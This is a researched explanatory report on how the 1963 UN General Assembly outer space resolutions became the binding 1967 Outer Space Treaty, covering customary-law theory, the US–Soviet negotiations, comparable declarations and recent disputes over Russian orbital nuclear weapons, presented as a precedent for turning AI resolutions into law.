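# The 1963 UN Outer Space Declaration as a Precedent for Turning AI Resolutions into Binding Law

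## What did the General Assembly adopt in 1963, and was it already law?

In late 1963 the United Nations General Assembly adopted two texts on the use of outer space, neither of which was a treaty. Most of their content became binding when states wrote it into the Outer Space Treaty, which opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October that year. The Assembly has adopted non-binding resolutions on artificial intelligence since 2024, and people who hope these will become binding law cite outer space as a precedent.

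How much the case can support that hope depends partly on whether the 1963 texts were already law. If they were, the 1967 treaty only confirmed them, and a well-supported resolution on AI might be law too. If they were not, something else had to happen before the treaty could make their content binding.

### How states come to be bound

In the General Assembly, every UN member state has one vote. The Assembly can bind members on the UN's internal affairs, such as the budget, but on other matters its resolutions are recommendations. UNOOSA, the UN's office for outer space affairs, describes the Assembly's resolutions as not legally binding but says many of those on space offer states valuable guidance.

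Lawyers call written commitments of this sort soft law, meaning that states accept them without taking on a legal duty. Hard law legally binds states. Lawyers usually look for its sources in Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. Under Article 38, the Court is to apply treaties, "international custom, as evidence of a general practice accepted as law", and general principles of law, with court decisions and scholarly writing as subsidiary aids. The article does not list General Assembly resolutions.

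A treaty binds the states that join it, whereas customary international law is unwritten and needs no signature. Custom forms when states generally behave in a certain way and accept that behaviour as law. This acceptance, called opinio juris, distinguishes law from courtesy. Governments roll out red carpets for visiting presidents without thinking they have to. They also refrain from arresting foreign ambassadors, which they do consider a legal duty.

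So a soft-law rule can harden into hard law in two ways. States can put it in a treaty, or they can practise it as law until it becomes custom. The second way matters for whether the 1963 texts were law before any treaty existed.

### Three resolutions and their verbs

The Assembly had already set out two principles in Resolution 1721 of 20 December 1961. The first was that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in outer space and on celestial bodies. The second was that space and celestial bodies are free for all states to explore and use, and are not open to national appropriation. Cooper's *Current Developments in Space Law* quotes the operative words as "Commends to States for their guidance". The resolution also called on states to report their launches to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), so that the UN could keep a register.

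The Assembly adopted the Declaration unanimously, but some delegates had wanted more. In December 1962, one of them argued that two principles were not enough and that the world needed a "binding declaration", although the Assembly's declarations are not binding (UN General Assembly, *First Committee, 1292nd Meeting*, 1962). The Institut de Droit International (1963), a private association of international lawyers, was open to either form, and said it would welcome its own list of principles in a "generally accepted treaty or declaration".

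The General Assembly adopted Resolution 1884 on 17 October 1963 as part of its work on disarmament rather than space. In it, the Assembly "welcomes" the stated intention of the Soviet Union and the United States not to station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in outer space. It then "solemnly calls upon all States" not to place such weapons in orbit around the earth, install them on celestial bodies or station them in space in any other way, and not to help anyone else do so (United Nations, 1963).

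The resolution did not legally bar anything, though writers often describe it as a ban. The two powers had announced an intention, and the Assembly welcomed it and asked everyone else to behave likewise. The preamble to the Outer Space Treaty accurately describes the resolution as "calling upon States to refrain". By contrast, the treaty signed in Moscow that August forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It had entered into force on 10 October, one week before the Assembly acted. A party to that treaty could no longer legally set off a nuclear device in space, but the Assembly had only asked it not to place one in orbit.

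Resolution 1962, the Principles Declaration, came on 13 December 1963 and is the fuller text. It has nine principles:

- Exploration and use of space shall be for the benefit of all mankind, and space is free for all states to explore and use on a basis of equality (principles 1 and 2).
- No state may appropriate outer space or a celestial body, whether it claims sovereignty, uses or occupies the place, or tries some other way (principle 3).
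- States shall act in space in accordance with international law, including the UN Charter (principle 4).
- States bear international responsibility for national activities in space, including those of private bodies, which need the state's authorization and continuing supervision. Where an international organization acts in space, it shares responsibility with its member states (principle 5).
- States shall have due regard for each other's interests. A state that has reason to think its planned experiment could harmfully interfere with others' activities shall consult before going ahead, and a state that fears such interference from someone else may ask for consultation (principle 6).
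- The state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction over it and over anyone aboard. Ownership survives the trip, and other states must return what lands on their soil (principle 7).
- A state is liable for damage to another state or its people if it launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility (principle 8).
- Astronauts are "envoys of mankind"; states shall help them in distress and return them safely and promptly (principle 9).

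Principle 5 has the most obvious later relevance to industries run by private firms. The Soviet Union had proposed that only states be allowed to operate in space, as Kolosov (1997) recounts in *The USSR and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*. The adopted text allows companies to operate there but makes their governments responsible for what they do.

The nine principles contain nothing about weapons, and they ban only "national appropriation" of space. The Institut de Droit International had written more broadly that space is not subject to "any kind of appropriation". The Assembly's narrower wording leaves more room for argument about what a company may own.

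Most of the principles read like law. They set out what states "shall" do, state that they "bear" international responsibility for their national activities in space, and provide that a launching state "is internationally liable" for damage. But the Assembly introduces all nine with a sentence declaring that states "should be guided by" them, which reads like advice. Much of the later dispute about the resolution's status goes back to that sentence.

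### Who agreed, and to what

The United Nations table of that session's resolutions lists both Resolution 1884 and Resolution 1962, the Principles Declaration, as adopted "without vote". The preamble of the Outer Space Treaty describes the Declaration as "adopted unanimously", which is compatible because no state objected. But adoption without a vote shows only that no government chose to press an objection, while a recorded vote would have shown each government's position. The same session adopted dozens of texts this way, including one on the United Nations International School.

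Still, the governments' agreement on space was not automatic, since they disagreed about nuclear weapons. On 27 November 1963, the Assembly voted on a proposed conference to sign a convention against the use of nuclear weapons, with 64 in favour, 18 against and 25 abstaining.

The Assembly also gave the Principles Declaration a proper discussion, over five meetings of its First Committee and one plenary meeting (Simsarian 1964, *Outer Space Co-Operation in the United Nations in 1963*). But governments can agree on principles and intend to respect them without believing that they have a legal duty to do so.

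The Assembly seems to have thought more work remained, because on the same day it adopted a companion, Resolution 1963, recommending that states consider putting the principles into an international agreement in the future.

The United States and the Soviet Union may have bound themselves through what they had announced about weapons in orbit, since a state can bind itself by a unilateral declaration. But Mejía-Lemos (2015), in *Some considerations regarding “‘Instant’ International Customary Law”, fifty years later*, points out that such a declaration creates a duty only for the state that makes it.

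### Cheng's argument for instant custom

Bin Cheng, a scholar of air and space law, made the most ambitious case for treating resolutions as a shortcut to law in a 1965 article, *United Nations Resolutions on Outer Space: "Instant" International Customary Law?* Mejía-Lemos reconstructs Cheng's reasoning as three propositions.

The first is that custom has only one element, opinio juris. Cheng based this on a view of international society as "horizontal". States have no legislature above them, so the force of every rule ultimately rests on their own consent, recognition or acquiescence, or on estoppel (the principle that a state may not go back on a position that others have relied on). If that is right, practice is useful mainly as evidence of what states accept, and lawyers need not wait for it when states have made their acceptance plain in some other way.

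The second follows quickly. Practice takes time to build up, whereas acceptance can happen in an afternoon. So custom can form at once.

The third concerns the Assembly's resolutions. They have no binding force of their own, but some can be evidence of what states accept as law, and so of an instant custom. Cheng thought that the Assembly's 1946 resolution on genocide, which described genocide as a "crime under international law", was "law-finding". He thought another resolution adopted the same day was not, because it lacked consensus.

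Cheng concluded that the space resolutions had not created "instant custom", though people who know only the phrase tend to assume he thought they had. By his own test, the resolutions did not bind even the states that had supported them, and he described them as expressing "non-binding standards". That test requires only that states express their acceptance of a rule as law, and "commends to States for their guidance" and "should be guided by" are poor ways of expressing it. Cheng did think the rule against appropriation "may in time" become custom if UN members, including both superpowers, adhered to it and upheld it.

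That last remark sounds like the ordinary theory of custom, which requires both state practice and opinio juris, and Cheng had relied on that theory in a 1960 article. Mejía-Lemos argues that the central claim of the 1965 proposal was that opinio juris alone suffices, not that custom can form quickly, and he finds that the practice of international law does not support this claim. Krivokapić, in *On the Issue of So-Called “Instant” Customs in International Law*, finds the idea of instant custom tempting but contrary to the nature of custom. Robert Jennings, a former president of the International Court of Justice, called instant custom "the ultimate contradiction in terms".

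That objection is partly about the word "custom", and Cheng could have answered it by giving up the word. The harder problem is evidence. A government may support a principle in the Assembly because doing so requires no sacrifice, whereas its practice shows whether it will keep to the principle when it would rather not.

### What the International Law Commission concluded

The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts for codifying and developing international law, completed a set of conclusions in 2018 on how to tell whether a customary rule exists. The General Assembly annexed them to its resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018). The conclusions are themselves soft law, so they do not bind states. But states had plenty of chances to object to the basic approach, and according to a 2015 United Nations report on the project, delegations "fully supported"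 requiring two elements.

Cheng's first proposition fails under these conclusions. A customary rule needs a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law, and anyone asserting the rule has to establish each element separately (conclusions 2 and 3). The practice has to be widespread, representative and consistent.

Cheng's argument has more support on speed, since under conclusion 8 "no particular duration is required" as long as the practice is general. Custom can therefore form quickly, but not instantly in Cheng's sense, because it also requires a widespread and consistent practice, which states need at least some time to build.

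Under Conclusion 12, a resolution "cannot, of itself, create a rule of customary international law". It can be evidence of a rule or contribute to the rule's development, and a provision in it can reflect custom if it matches a general practice that states accept as law. This is close to Cheng's third proposition, but without the idea that custom can form instantly.

The adoption of the Principles Declaration probably could not supply both the practice and the opinio juris that custom requires. The Commission does count verbal acts as practice, and it lists "conduct in connection with resolutions" as both a form of practice and evidence of opinio juris. But if adoption were enough for both, a unanimous resolution would create custom by itself, which conclusion 12 rules out. What governments do around a resolution can add to other practice, but it would be strange to treat it as all the practice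 required.

### Testing the 1963 principles

The test gives different answers for different principles, which is a reason to be careful with the question of whether "the declaration" was law.

Freedom to use space is the principle with the strongest case for having already been law. Satellites had been passing over other countries since October 1957, and governments had not protested that this violated their territory. Under conclusion 10, a failure to react over time can be evidence of acceptance as law if states were in a position to react and the situation called for a reaction, as the passage of foreign spacecraft overhead seems to. The principle that international law applies in space was also well supported, since the Charter already bound UN members.

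The case that the other principles were already law is weaker. By December 1963 only the United States and the Soviet Union had launched satellites on their own rockets. Neither had claimed territory on the Moon, but neither had landed anyone there, so the absence of claims is weak evidence of a rule against making them. No astronaut had come down in a foreign country and had to be returned. The liability rule, which lists the states that have to pay, was new drafting that reflected hardly any state conduct.

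A customary rule against putting weapons in orbit was at least imaginable, because the two states with the means to do it had both said they would not. But this was a statement of policy, which either government could change. To establish a customary rule, a lawyer would have needed to show that the two states were holding back because they thought the law required it, rather than because orbital bombs were expensive or not much use. Resolution 1884, which welcomes their "intention", is not evidence of that belief.

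A resolution can therefore become law without a treaty, but only through what states later build, launch, license and protest about. Anyone who claims that this has happened has to point to that conduct and show that governments regarded it as a legal matter. The number of states that supported the resolution is not a substitute for this evidence. Even if the claim succeeds, the rule may not bind the state that matters most. Under conclusion 15, a state that objects clearly and persistently while a customary rule is forming is not bound by it for as long as it keeps objecting. If Moscow or Washington had objected in this way to a rule against nuclear weapons in orbit, the rule could have bound every country except the objector, which was one of the two able to break it.

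## How did the resolutions become a treaty by 1967?

In September 1960, President Dwight Eisenhower asked the General Assembly to agree that no state would claim a celestial body, conduct warlike activities on one, or put weapons of mass destruction in orbit. All three ideas ended up in the Outer Space Treaty. But Eisenhower wanted the weapons ban to be "subject to appropriate verification", and he also wanted the UN to check every spacecraft before launch (Galloway 1997, *The United States and the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space*). The Soviet Union routinely refused this kind of inspection. A ban became possible only after the United States dropped the condition three years later.

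### How the United States gave up inspection

In July 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton nuclear weapon about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. The explosion filled part of near-Earth space with radiation that wore out satellites' solar cells. Porteous (2025), in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*, counts eight satellites damaged or destroyed out of the 24 then in orbit. Buono (2025), in *The Cosmic Bomb*, counts at least six, including Britain's first satellite and a Soviet one.

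President John F. Kennedy set up a secret committee on space arms control before the Starfish Prime test. In his order, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 156* (1962), dated 26 May, he asked for a report by 1 July, which was also before the test. Porteous, who more or less starts the history of the weapons ban with Starfish Prime, wrongly says that Kennedy set up the committee in March 1962 while his administration was dealing with Soviet propaganda about the test, which was then still four months away. Kennedy's stated worry was that talks on disarmament and the peaceful uses of space might restrict American spy satellites. A weapons ban was on the committee's agenda because Canada's foreign minister had proposed one about a month before the order, without consulting Washington. Starfish Prime probably did more for the ban on nuclear tests, since it showed that testing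 in space endangered astronauts and everyone's satellites.

The committee advised Kennedy to oppose a separate ban on weapons in space because it would not provide for inspection. The United States could not detect a nuclear weapon once it was in orbit. Yet American defence officials did not want inspection, because foreign inspectors might learn about the spy satellites. The existence of the agency that ran them was itself secret.

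Porteous writes that Kennedy rejected this advice. According to Buono, Kennedy was ready to accept it, but first asked whether the committee had considered a ban that each side would check for itself. The committee had not considered this properly, and Kennedy ordered further study. Such checking relies on "national technical means", the diplomatic term for a state's own satellites, radars and other intelligence systems.

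The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that a ban without inspection would set a bad precedent and let the Soviet Union develop an orbital weapon in secret. Kennedy overruled them on 2 October 1962 and approved his Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's proposal for a declared ban without inspection. A White House memorandum informed the departments that day (Kaysen, 1962). American officials approached the Soviet government two weeks later, in the first days of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and the ambassador in Washington replied that the United States would also have to give up its bases in Europe and Asia.

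The Partial Test Ban Treaty improved the prospects for a space treaty. Earlier talks on a test ban had stalled over inspection, but in July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators finished a treaty in ten days by leaving out underground tests. Both superpowers trusted their own instruments to detect an explosion anywhere else. The three governments signed the treaty on 5 August.

In September, a Soviet diplomat, Igor Usachev, told Raymond Garthoff of the State Department that Moscow had been "very wary" of inspection in space. Garthoff, who was also executive secretary of Kennedy's committee, said that the United States would not insist on it. On 19 September, Gromyko told the General Assembly that his government was ready to ban nuclear weapons from space. Porteous gives Garthoff's initiative much of the credit. Kennedy had accepted a ban without inspection almost a year earlier, so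 the conversation may have affected the timing more than the result, but the Soviet government seems to have needed the reassurance.

### Why Washington wanted a resolution

Mexico proposed a draft treaty in June 1963, and Gromyko wanted something as close to a formal agreement as possible. The United States preferred a resolution because it would not be binding.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, October 8, among Committee of Principals* gives a frank account of why senior officials preferred a resolution on "bombs in orbit" to a treaty. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, meant to tell Gromyko that a formal agreement raised too many constitutional problems. Kennedy thought a resolution would avoid trouble in Congress. The Senate had approved the test ban only two weeks before. Abram Chayes, the department's legal adviser, warned against copying too much from the test ban,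 because that would make it hard to explain why they did not want a treaty.

When a Pentagon official suggested telling Congress that the resolution was "not an obligation", Rusk objected that the Soviets would pick this up. "We were starting at the bottom of the ladder of 'obligations'", he said, and they would see how far up they went. William Foster, the head of the arms control agency, thought they might come back to a treaty before they were through. Some of the officials who chose a resolution therefore saw it as a possible first step, though they had no plan for a second. According to the State Department's *Record of Committee of Principals meeting, October 8*, they also agreed that the American statement should leave room to reopen the question of verification and to withdraw.

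Rusk wanted the two powers to settle the text between themselves, refuse amendments and let other countries sponsor it. Mexico's ambassador presented the agreed text to the Assembly, which adopted it as Resolution 1884.

### The bargain over private companies

The Principles Declaration covered more ground and took longer. According to the Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements*, four states sent COPUOS five drafts between September 1962 and April 1963. The superpowers disagreed about spying from orbit and about the role of private companies.

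They could settle the first disagreement, over satellite reconnaissance, by leaving it out of the Declaration. The Soviet Union had denounced the practice, but by the summer of 1963 its own spy satellites were proving useful and it stopped objecting.

Agreeing on private companies was harder. The Soviet proposal to reserve space for states conflicted with a 1962 US law setting up a commercial satellite communications system. The compromise was principle 5, which allows companies in space but makes their governments responsible for them. The Soviet Union could therefore always hold a government to account, which was probably much of what it wanted from a ban on private operators. The United States kept its companies but accepted an unusual degree of responsibility for them. Normally a state is not responsible for everything its citizens and companies do abroad, although it may be at fault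 for failing to control them.

The United States had reopened talks on these principles in the summer of 1963. Cleveland and Meeker, two State Department officials, advised Rusk in *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs* that the test ban talks and the Soviet Union's quarrel with China had improved the chances of agreement. They also worried that if the United States waited, the Austrian chairman of COPUOS might propose compromises "which would not be in our interest". Rusk approved the approach, and parts of the American paper went into the Declaration.

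### A weak mandate and a race to the Moon

In Resolution 1963, the Declaration's companion, the Assembly recommended only considering an agreement on the general principles, as appropriate. It made a stronger request on liability for damage and the rescue of astronauts, asking COPUOS to arrange promptly for draft agreements. Galloway's summary, in which COPUOS "was to work out" an agreement on the exploration and use of space, makes the recommendation on general principles sound firmer than it was.

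Dembling served on the American delegation. In *Negotiating Issues in Forming the 1967 Treaty on Outer Space* (1997), he recalls that in 1966 the Assembly still "urged" the Legal Subcommittee to draft agreements on rescue and liability but asked it only to consider one on general principles.

The agreements on rescue and liability had a stronger mandate than the general treaty, and the Subcommittee had almost finished the rescue agreement by October 1965. But the general treaty came first. The Assembly adopted the rescue agreement in December 1967 and the liability convention in 1971.

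The prospect of Moon landings made a general treaty urgent. A Soviet spacecraft made the first soft landing there early in 1966, and an American one followed within months. According to Buono's *A Celestial Magna Carta*, another chapter of the same book, State Department lawyers feared that astronauts might arrive before governments had agreed not to claim territory. On 7 May 1966, President Lyndon Johnson proposed a treaty on the Moon and other celestial bodies. The Soviet government replied with a similar proposal on 30 May, and both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. The Legal Subcommittee began meeting on 12 July, a date that suited the Americans, in Geneva, which suited the Soviets.

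Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the UN, later said the two sides were already in 80 per cent agreement. They differed most on scope. The American draft covered only celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space. Several non-aligned and pro-Western delegations sided with the Soviet Union, and the United States accepted the broader scope. In return, the Soviet delegate agreed to consider American clauses on reporting scientific results and on access to installations on the Moon.

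This concession mattered because an agreement limited to celestial bodies could have banned nuclear weapons on the Moon but left Resolution 1884, the Assembly's call to keep them out of Earth orbit, non-binding.

Two other disputes lasted into the autumn. The Americans wanted access to Moon bases "at all times", whereas the Soviets wanted visits on the basis of reciprocity. The Soviets also wanted any country that let one state track satellites from its territory to let every other party do so too. Rusk told Soviet diplomats in September that if they insisted on this, the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign. The United States eventually accepted reciprocity and advance notice for visits, and the Soviet Union accepted that countries need only consider requests for tracking stations. Both drafts had included a procedure for settling disputes, but the two sides could not agree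 on one, so they left it out.

They announced agreement on 8 December 1966. The Assembly approved the treaty on 19 December, and the US Senate approved it the following April by 88 votes to none. Senators noticed that nobody would be able to inspect objects in orbit. Cyrus Vance, the deputy secretary of defense, conceded that the Soviet Union could put a few nuclear weapons in orbit undetected, but said so few would not be a significant threat.

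### What changed between the resolutions and the treaty

| Subject | 1963 text | 1967 article | What was new in 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National appropriation | Resolution 1962, principle 3 | Article II | An explicit mention of the Moon; otherwise nearly the same words |
| Private activity | Resolution 1962, principle 5 | Article VI | Supervision by "the appropriate State Party" instead of "the State concerned" |
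| Weapons of mass destruction | Resolution 1884 | Article IV | A binding undertaking; a ban on military bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres on celestial bodies |
| Harmful experiments | Resolution 1962, principle 6 | Article IX | A duty to avoid harmful contamination |
| Tracking stations, reporting, visits to Moon bases | None | Articles X, XI and XII | All of it |

The drafters also dropped Resolution 1884's request that states not help others put such weapons in space, so Article IV forbids only what a party does itself.

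The delegates agreed quickly where they had a 1963 text to copy. Dembling says the treaty's first three articles largely codify the Declaration's first four paragraphs, and that their wording caused little disagreement. Article VII on liability essentially repeats principle 8. Some delegates would accept it only if "internationally liable" meant "absolutely liable", but the Subcommittee left that question to the separate liability talks. The Declaration had no wording on tracking stations, and disagreement over them nearly prevented the treaty.

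### Did the resolutions help to produce the treaty?

Dembling thought the resolutions helped lead to the treaty, because by 1966 the states active in space had agreed on the basic principles for more than two and a half years. The United Nations likewise calls the Declaration "a significant first step" in its collection of space treaties. Neither source is disinterested, since Dembling helped negotiate the treaty and the UN is describing its own process.

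The American records suggest instead that Washington and Moscow made a deal and used the Assembly to record it, first in resolutions and then in a treaty. The two powers settled the text of Resolution 1884 between themselves, and in 1966 they each wrote a draft treaty before the Subcommittee met. Some critics add that neither side gave up much, since neither much wanted bombs in orbit or forts on the Moon. On this view, the resolutions did little to bring about the treaty.

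Agreement on the first three articles may have come quickly because the old wording helped, or because the two powers had nothing left to argue about. They also had another model in the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which twelve states had negotiated outside the UN.

Private activity is a better test, because the superpowers had disagreed about it. They reached a compromise in 1963, and in 1966 the Subcommittee accepted the general idea again without much debate. The Soviet Union could still have reopened the matter after the Declaration, but it did not, despite a change of leadership in Moscow and the war in Vietnam. The Declaration seems to have helped the compromise last.

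Resolution 1884 is weaker evidence for Dembling's argument. Its American backers had not wanted a treaty in 1963, and in 1966 they proposed one that covered only celestial bodies. The ban on weapons in Earth orbit became binding because the Soviet Union wanted a broader treaty and enough other delegations agreed. So the resolutions probably made the treaty easier to write, but they depended on the superpowers' deal, and the urgency came from the approaching Moon landings.

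### Who was missing from the drafting

Only the 28 members of COPUOS drafted the treaty, when the UN had about 120 members. *The exclusive making of space law* (van Eijk, 2025) draws on records from 18 archives to argue that this limited participation was deliberate, and that excluding what was then called the Third World was fundamental to how space law was made.

Washington and Moscow largely chose the committee's members. In 1959, each supported only candidates that shared its view on which Chinese government should sit in the UN. The committee had no member from sub-Saharan Africa until December 1961, when the Assembly added Chad and Sierra Leone, along with Morocco and Mongolia. Sierra Leone replaced Nigeria so late that officials changed the name by hand on the printed draft. The committee did not grow again until 1974.

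Members also had unequal chances to take part. The superpowers agreed on 17 June 1966 to hold the Geneva session less than four weeks later, which left small foreign ministries little time to prepare. Chad's ambassador in Washington also represented his country in COPUOS and both its subcommittees, and in 1962 he had to leave a scientific session two weeks early. Racial segregation made it harder and more expensive for African embassies to house staff in Washington and New York. These obstacles mattered more because COPUOS worked by consensus. The chairman asked whether anyone objected, so a delegation that was absent or unprepared in effect agreed.

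Dembling reports that all 28 members were present at the 1966 session, but part of van Eijk's point is that a delegate could attend without the staff or preparation to contribute. The unanimous support for the treaty is therefore weaker evidence of worldwide agreement than it looks.

Buono gives the developing countries more credit for the final text. Brazil got the promise that space activities would benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, moved from the preamble into Article I. But Goldberg assured the Senate that this created no legal obligation about the terms of cooperation, and the Foreign Relations Committee stated for the record that the United States would decide how to share the benefits of its space programme. Buono also credits developing countries with the clause applying the UN Charter to space, although the Assembly had already stated that principle in 1961.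 India objected, without success, that the weapons ban did not cover conventional weapons. Brazil and Mexico had more success when they joined Japan and Australia in opposing the Soviet demand for equal access to tracking stations. All four had agreements to host American stations, so they had something the United States needed.

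## How often do General Assembly declarations become treaties, and do the treaties hold?

The space resolutions became a treaty in a little over three years. People cite this case because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how such declarations usually turn out. To find the usual outcome, someone would have to list every declaration whose supporters hoped for a treaty and count how many led to one. The failures are hard to find because historians have little to write about when a declaration has no result.

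The European Space Agency's *Declarations and Legal Principles* lists all five General Assembly declarations on space. Only the 1963 Principles Declaration became a treaty. The other four are not fully comparable, since most dealt with narrower subjects and the Outer Space Treaty already covered some of their content.

### Ten declarations compared

The table adds four declarations on human rights and the law of the sea, and one on cloning. These are selected examples, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate. The table omits, for example, the Assembly's 1967 declaration on territorial asylum, which led to a failed treaty conference in 1977. Votes are listed as for, against and abstaining, and years are counted from the declaration to when the Assembly or a conference adopted a treaty text.

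| Declaration | Vote | Years to a treaty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights, 1948 | 48–0–8 | 18 | Two covenants (1966), in force 1976 |
| Racial discrimination, 1963 | None against | 2 | Convention (1965), in force 1969 |
| Outer space, 1963 | No vote taken | 3 | Outer Space Treaty (1966), in force 1967 |
| Deep seabed, 1970 | 108–0–14 | 12 | Law of the Sea Convention (1982), in force 1994 |
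| Torture, 1975 | No vote taken | 9 | Convention (1984), in force 1987 |
| Satellite television, 1982 | 107–13–13 | None | No treaty |
| Remote sensing, 1986 | No vote taken | None | No treaty |
| Nuclear power sources in space, 1992 | No vote taken | None | No treaty |
| Benefits of space for all countries, 1996 | No vote taken | None | No treaty |
| Human cloning, 2005 | 84–34–37 | None | No treaty |

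The television and cloning texts passed by divided votes, and in both cases the division came from a failed attempt at a treaty. The Soviet Union proposed a convention on satellite television in 1972. Governments then argued for ten years about whether a broadcaster needed a country's consent before beaming programmes into its homes. In December 1982, the UN General Assembly still had the subject on its agenda as "Preparation of an international convention", but it adopted non-binding principles instead. Thirteen states voted against them, including the United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan (UN General Assembly, 1983).

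The UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on Human Cloning* (2005) began in 2001 as a French and German proposal for a treaty against cloning babies. Other governments, including the United States, wanted to ban cloning for medical research as well. Neither side could get its treaty, so the General Assembly adopted a declaration instead.

A divided vote therefore looks like a bad sign for a treaty, but the other three space texts passed by consensus and still produced none. Delegates can often reach consensus by removing whatever a government would refuse to be bound by. Many governments wanted a right to refuse satellite observation of their territory, but the remote sensing text instead gave them a right of access to the data at a reasonable price. The 1996 declaration on sharing the benefits of space leaves states free to decide every aspect of their cooperation.

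### Did the later space principles become custom?

A declaration that never became a treaty may still have become customary international law. Lee and Freeland (2003), in *The Crystallisation of General Assembly Space Declarations into Customary International Law*, examined the space declarations provision by provision. They set aside provisions that repeat or apply an existing treaty, since the legal force of these depends on the treaty rule. For the new provisions, they checked the negotiating records to see whether states had accepted them as legal obligations.

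They concluded that most of the provisions had become customary international law, except in the 1996 declaration. Their list of customary rules includes the duty to assess the safety of a space reactor before launch and the duty to warn other countries if a satellite carrying one malfunctions. It excludes the duty to consult countries that will receive a satellite television broadcast and the right of a country observed by satellite to get the data.

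This result is generous. Lee and Freeland concede that they had no substantial body of state practice to work with, and practice is one of the two things the International Law Commission's later conclusions require for custom. They often infer acceptance from a lack of controversy in the negotiations, though delegates may not bother to contest a text that will not bind them. They count five paragraphs of the television principles as custom, although thirteen states voted against the whole text. They also contradict themselves on the duty to pass on data about natural disasters, which their discussion treats as widely accepted but their table marks as not custom.

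Sandler (2025), in *Governing Outer Space*, is more pessimistic and finds that custom has not produced a coherent set of space rules that states widely accept as binding. His main example is mining. The United States in 2015 and Luxembourg in 2017 passed laws letting companies own what they extract in space, and in 2020 NASA awarded contracts to buy lunar soil from US and foreign companies. Some lawyers see a custom forming, but other governments have not followed and many reject the idea. Sandler doubts that major powers would accept any such custom as binding where it conflicted with their interests.

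### What binding force achieved

A treaty is clearly binding, but only on the states that join it. The 1979 Moon Agreement is the clearest example in space law of a treaty that few states have joined. It calls the Moon and its resources the common heritage of mankind and commits its parties to set up an international regime for mining once mining becomes feasible. It entered into force in 1984, and at the start of 2025 it had 17 parties, compared with 116 for the Outer Space Treaty, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025).

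The United States, Russia and China are not among the 17 parties. According to the treaty record in the United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, France and India signed but never ratified, and Saudi Arabia withdrew with effect from January 2024. The agreement is binding law, but it applies to almost no one likely to mine the Moon.

No UN space treaty has followed it. In April 2026, the American delegate told the Legal Subcommittee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space that "we do not need further legally binding agreements" on the fundamental issues, according to the automatic transcript of the subcommittee's 65th session.

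The Outer Space Treaty binds the leading space powers, so it is a better test of whether a declaration's rules hold once they become binding. Its weak point is still the lack of inspection in orbit. Cotterell (2026), in *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit?*, adds that no other international agreement contains a procedure for checking whether a satellite carries a nuclear weapon.

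The ban is also narrower than people often suppose. From 1969 to 1983, the Soviet Union deployed a missile that could carry a nuclear warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circle of the Earth. American officials did not call the tests a breach, since the missile did not make a full orbit. The treaty also does not forbid a state to build an orbital weapon and keep it on the ground.

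That gap matters in the current dispute between the United States and Russia. In February 2024, the United States said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon, and officials later described it as a satellite carrying a nuclear device. Russia denied this. In April, the United States and Japan put a draft resolution to the Security Council, the UN body whose decisions can bind all members. The draft reaffirmed the ban in Article IV and went beyond the treaty by urging states not to develop nuclear weapons designed for orbit. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and China abstained, but Russia vetoed it, arguing that the text should have covered all kinds of weapons in space. A Russian draft along those lines failed in May.

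Russia was still bound by Article IV after the veto, but the veto showed how little the other parties can do through the Council when they suspect a permanent member of a violation.

The allegation became more specific in November 2026. David (2026), in *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*, reported that the US Defense Intelligence Agency had repeated the charge. Three days later, German media said Western intelligence services believed Russia might launch the satellite, called Sputnik-S, before the end of the year. The satellite had supposedly been finished and kept near Moscow for several years, and could be in orbit within 60 days.

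Lewis (2026) points out in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December* that the German stories do not preserve the wording of the original warnings. They variously say that Russia "could" launch, intends to launch or apparently plans to, so readers cannot tell how confident the analysts were. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told Cole in *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* that he did not think there was evidence of Russia putting anything nuclear in orbit. The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports propaganda and said that Russia strictly observes the treaty.

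Defenders of the treaty can reply that no country has been shown to have stationed a nuclear weapon in orbit. Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) suggest in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* that major powers may already have done so, but call this "speculative at best". Their historical example is Starfish Prime, a test explosion rather than a weapon stationed in orbit.

The treaty has gone nearly sixty years without a known breach, which is a good record. It is harder to say how much the treaty contributed, because for most of that time nuclear powers had little use for bombs in orbit when missiles on land and in submarines did the job better. The treaty does seem to have moved the dispute from whether the rule is binding to whether a country has broken it. Russia disputes the facts and claims to be following the rule, whereas a government accused of ignoring Resolution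 1884 could have answered that it was only a recommendation. But it is easy to deny a breach when nobody can look inside the satellite to check.

### Five conditions that favoured 1967

The comparison points to five things that helped the 1963 texts become a treaty:

- The states capable of breaking the rules had already agreed on most of them.
- Restraint cost those states little.
- They could tolerate the ban without inspection.
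- There was a treaty mandate, meaning an instruction from the Assembly to draft or consider a binding agreement, and a body to do the drafting.
- The coming Moon landings set a deadline.

The human rights cases seem to show that a declaration can become a treaty without prior agreement among the capable states. The Soviet Union, its allies, Saudi Arabia and South Africa all abstained on the Universal Declaration in 1948, yet the covenants followed. The United States did not ratify the covenant on civil and political rights until 1992 and has never ratified the one on economic and social rights. South Africa was the obvious target of the convention on racial discrimination and joined only in 1998, after apartheid had ended.

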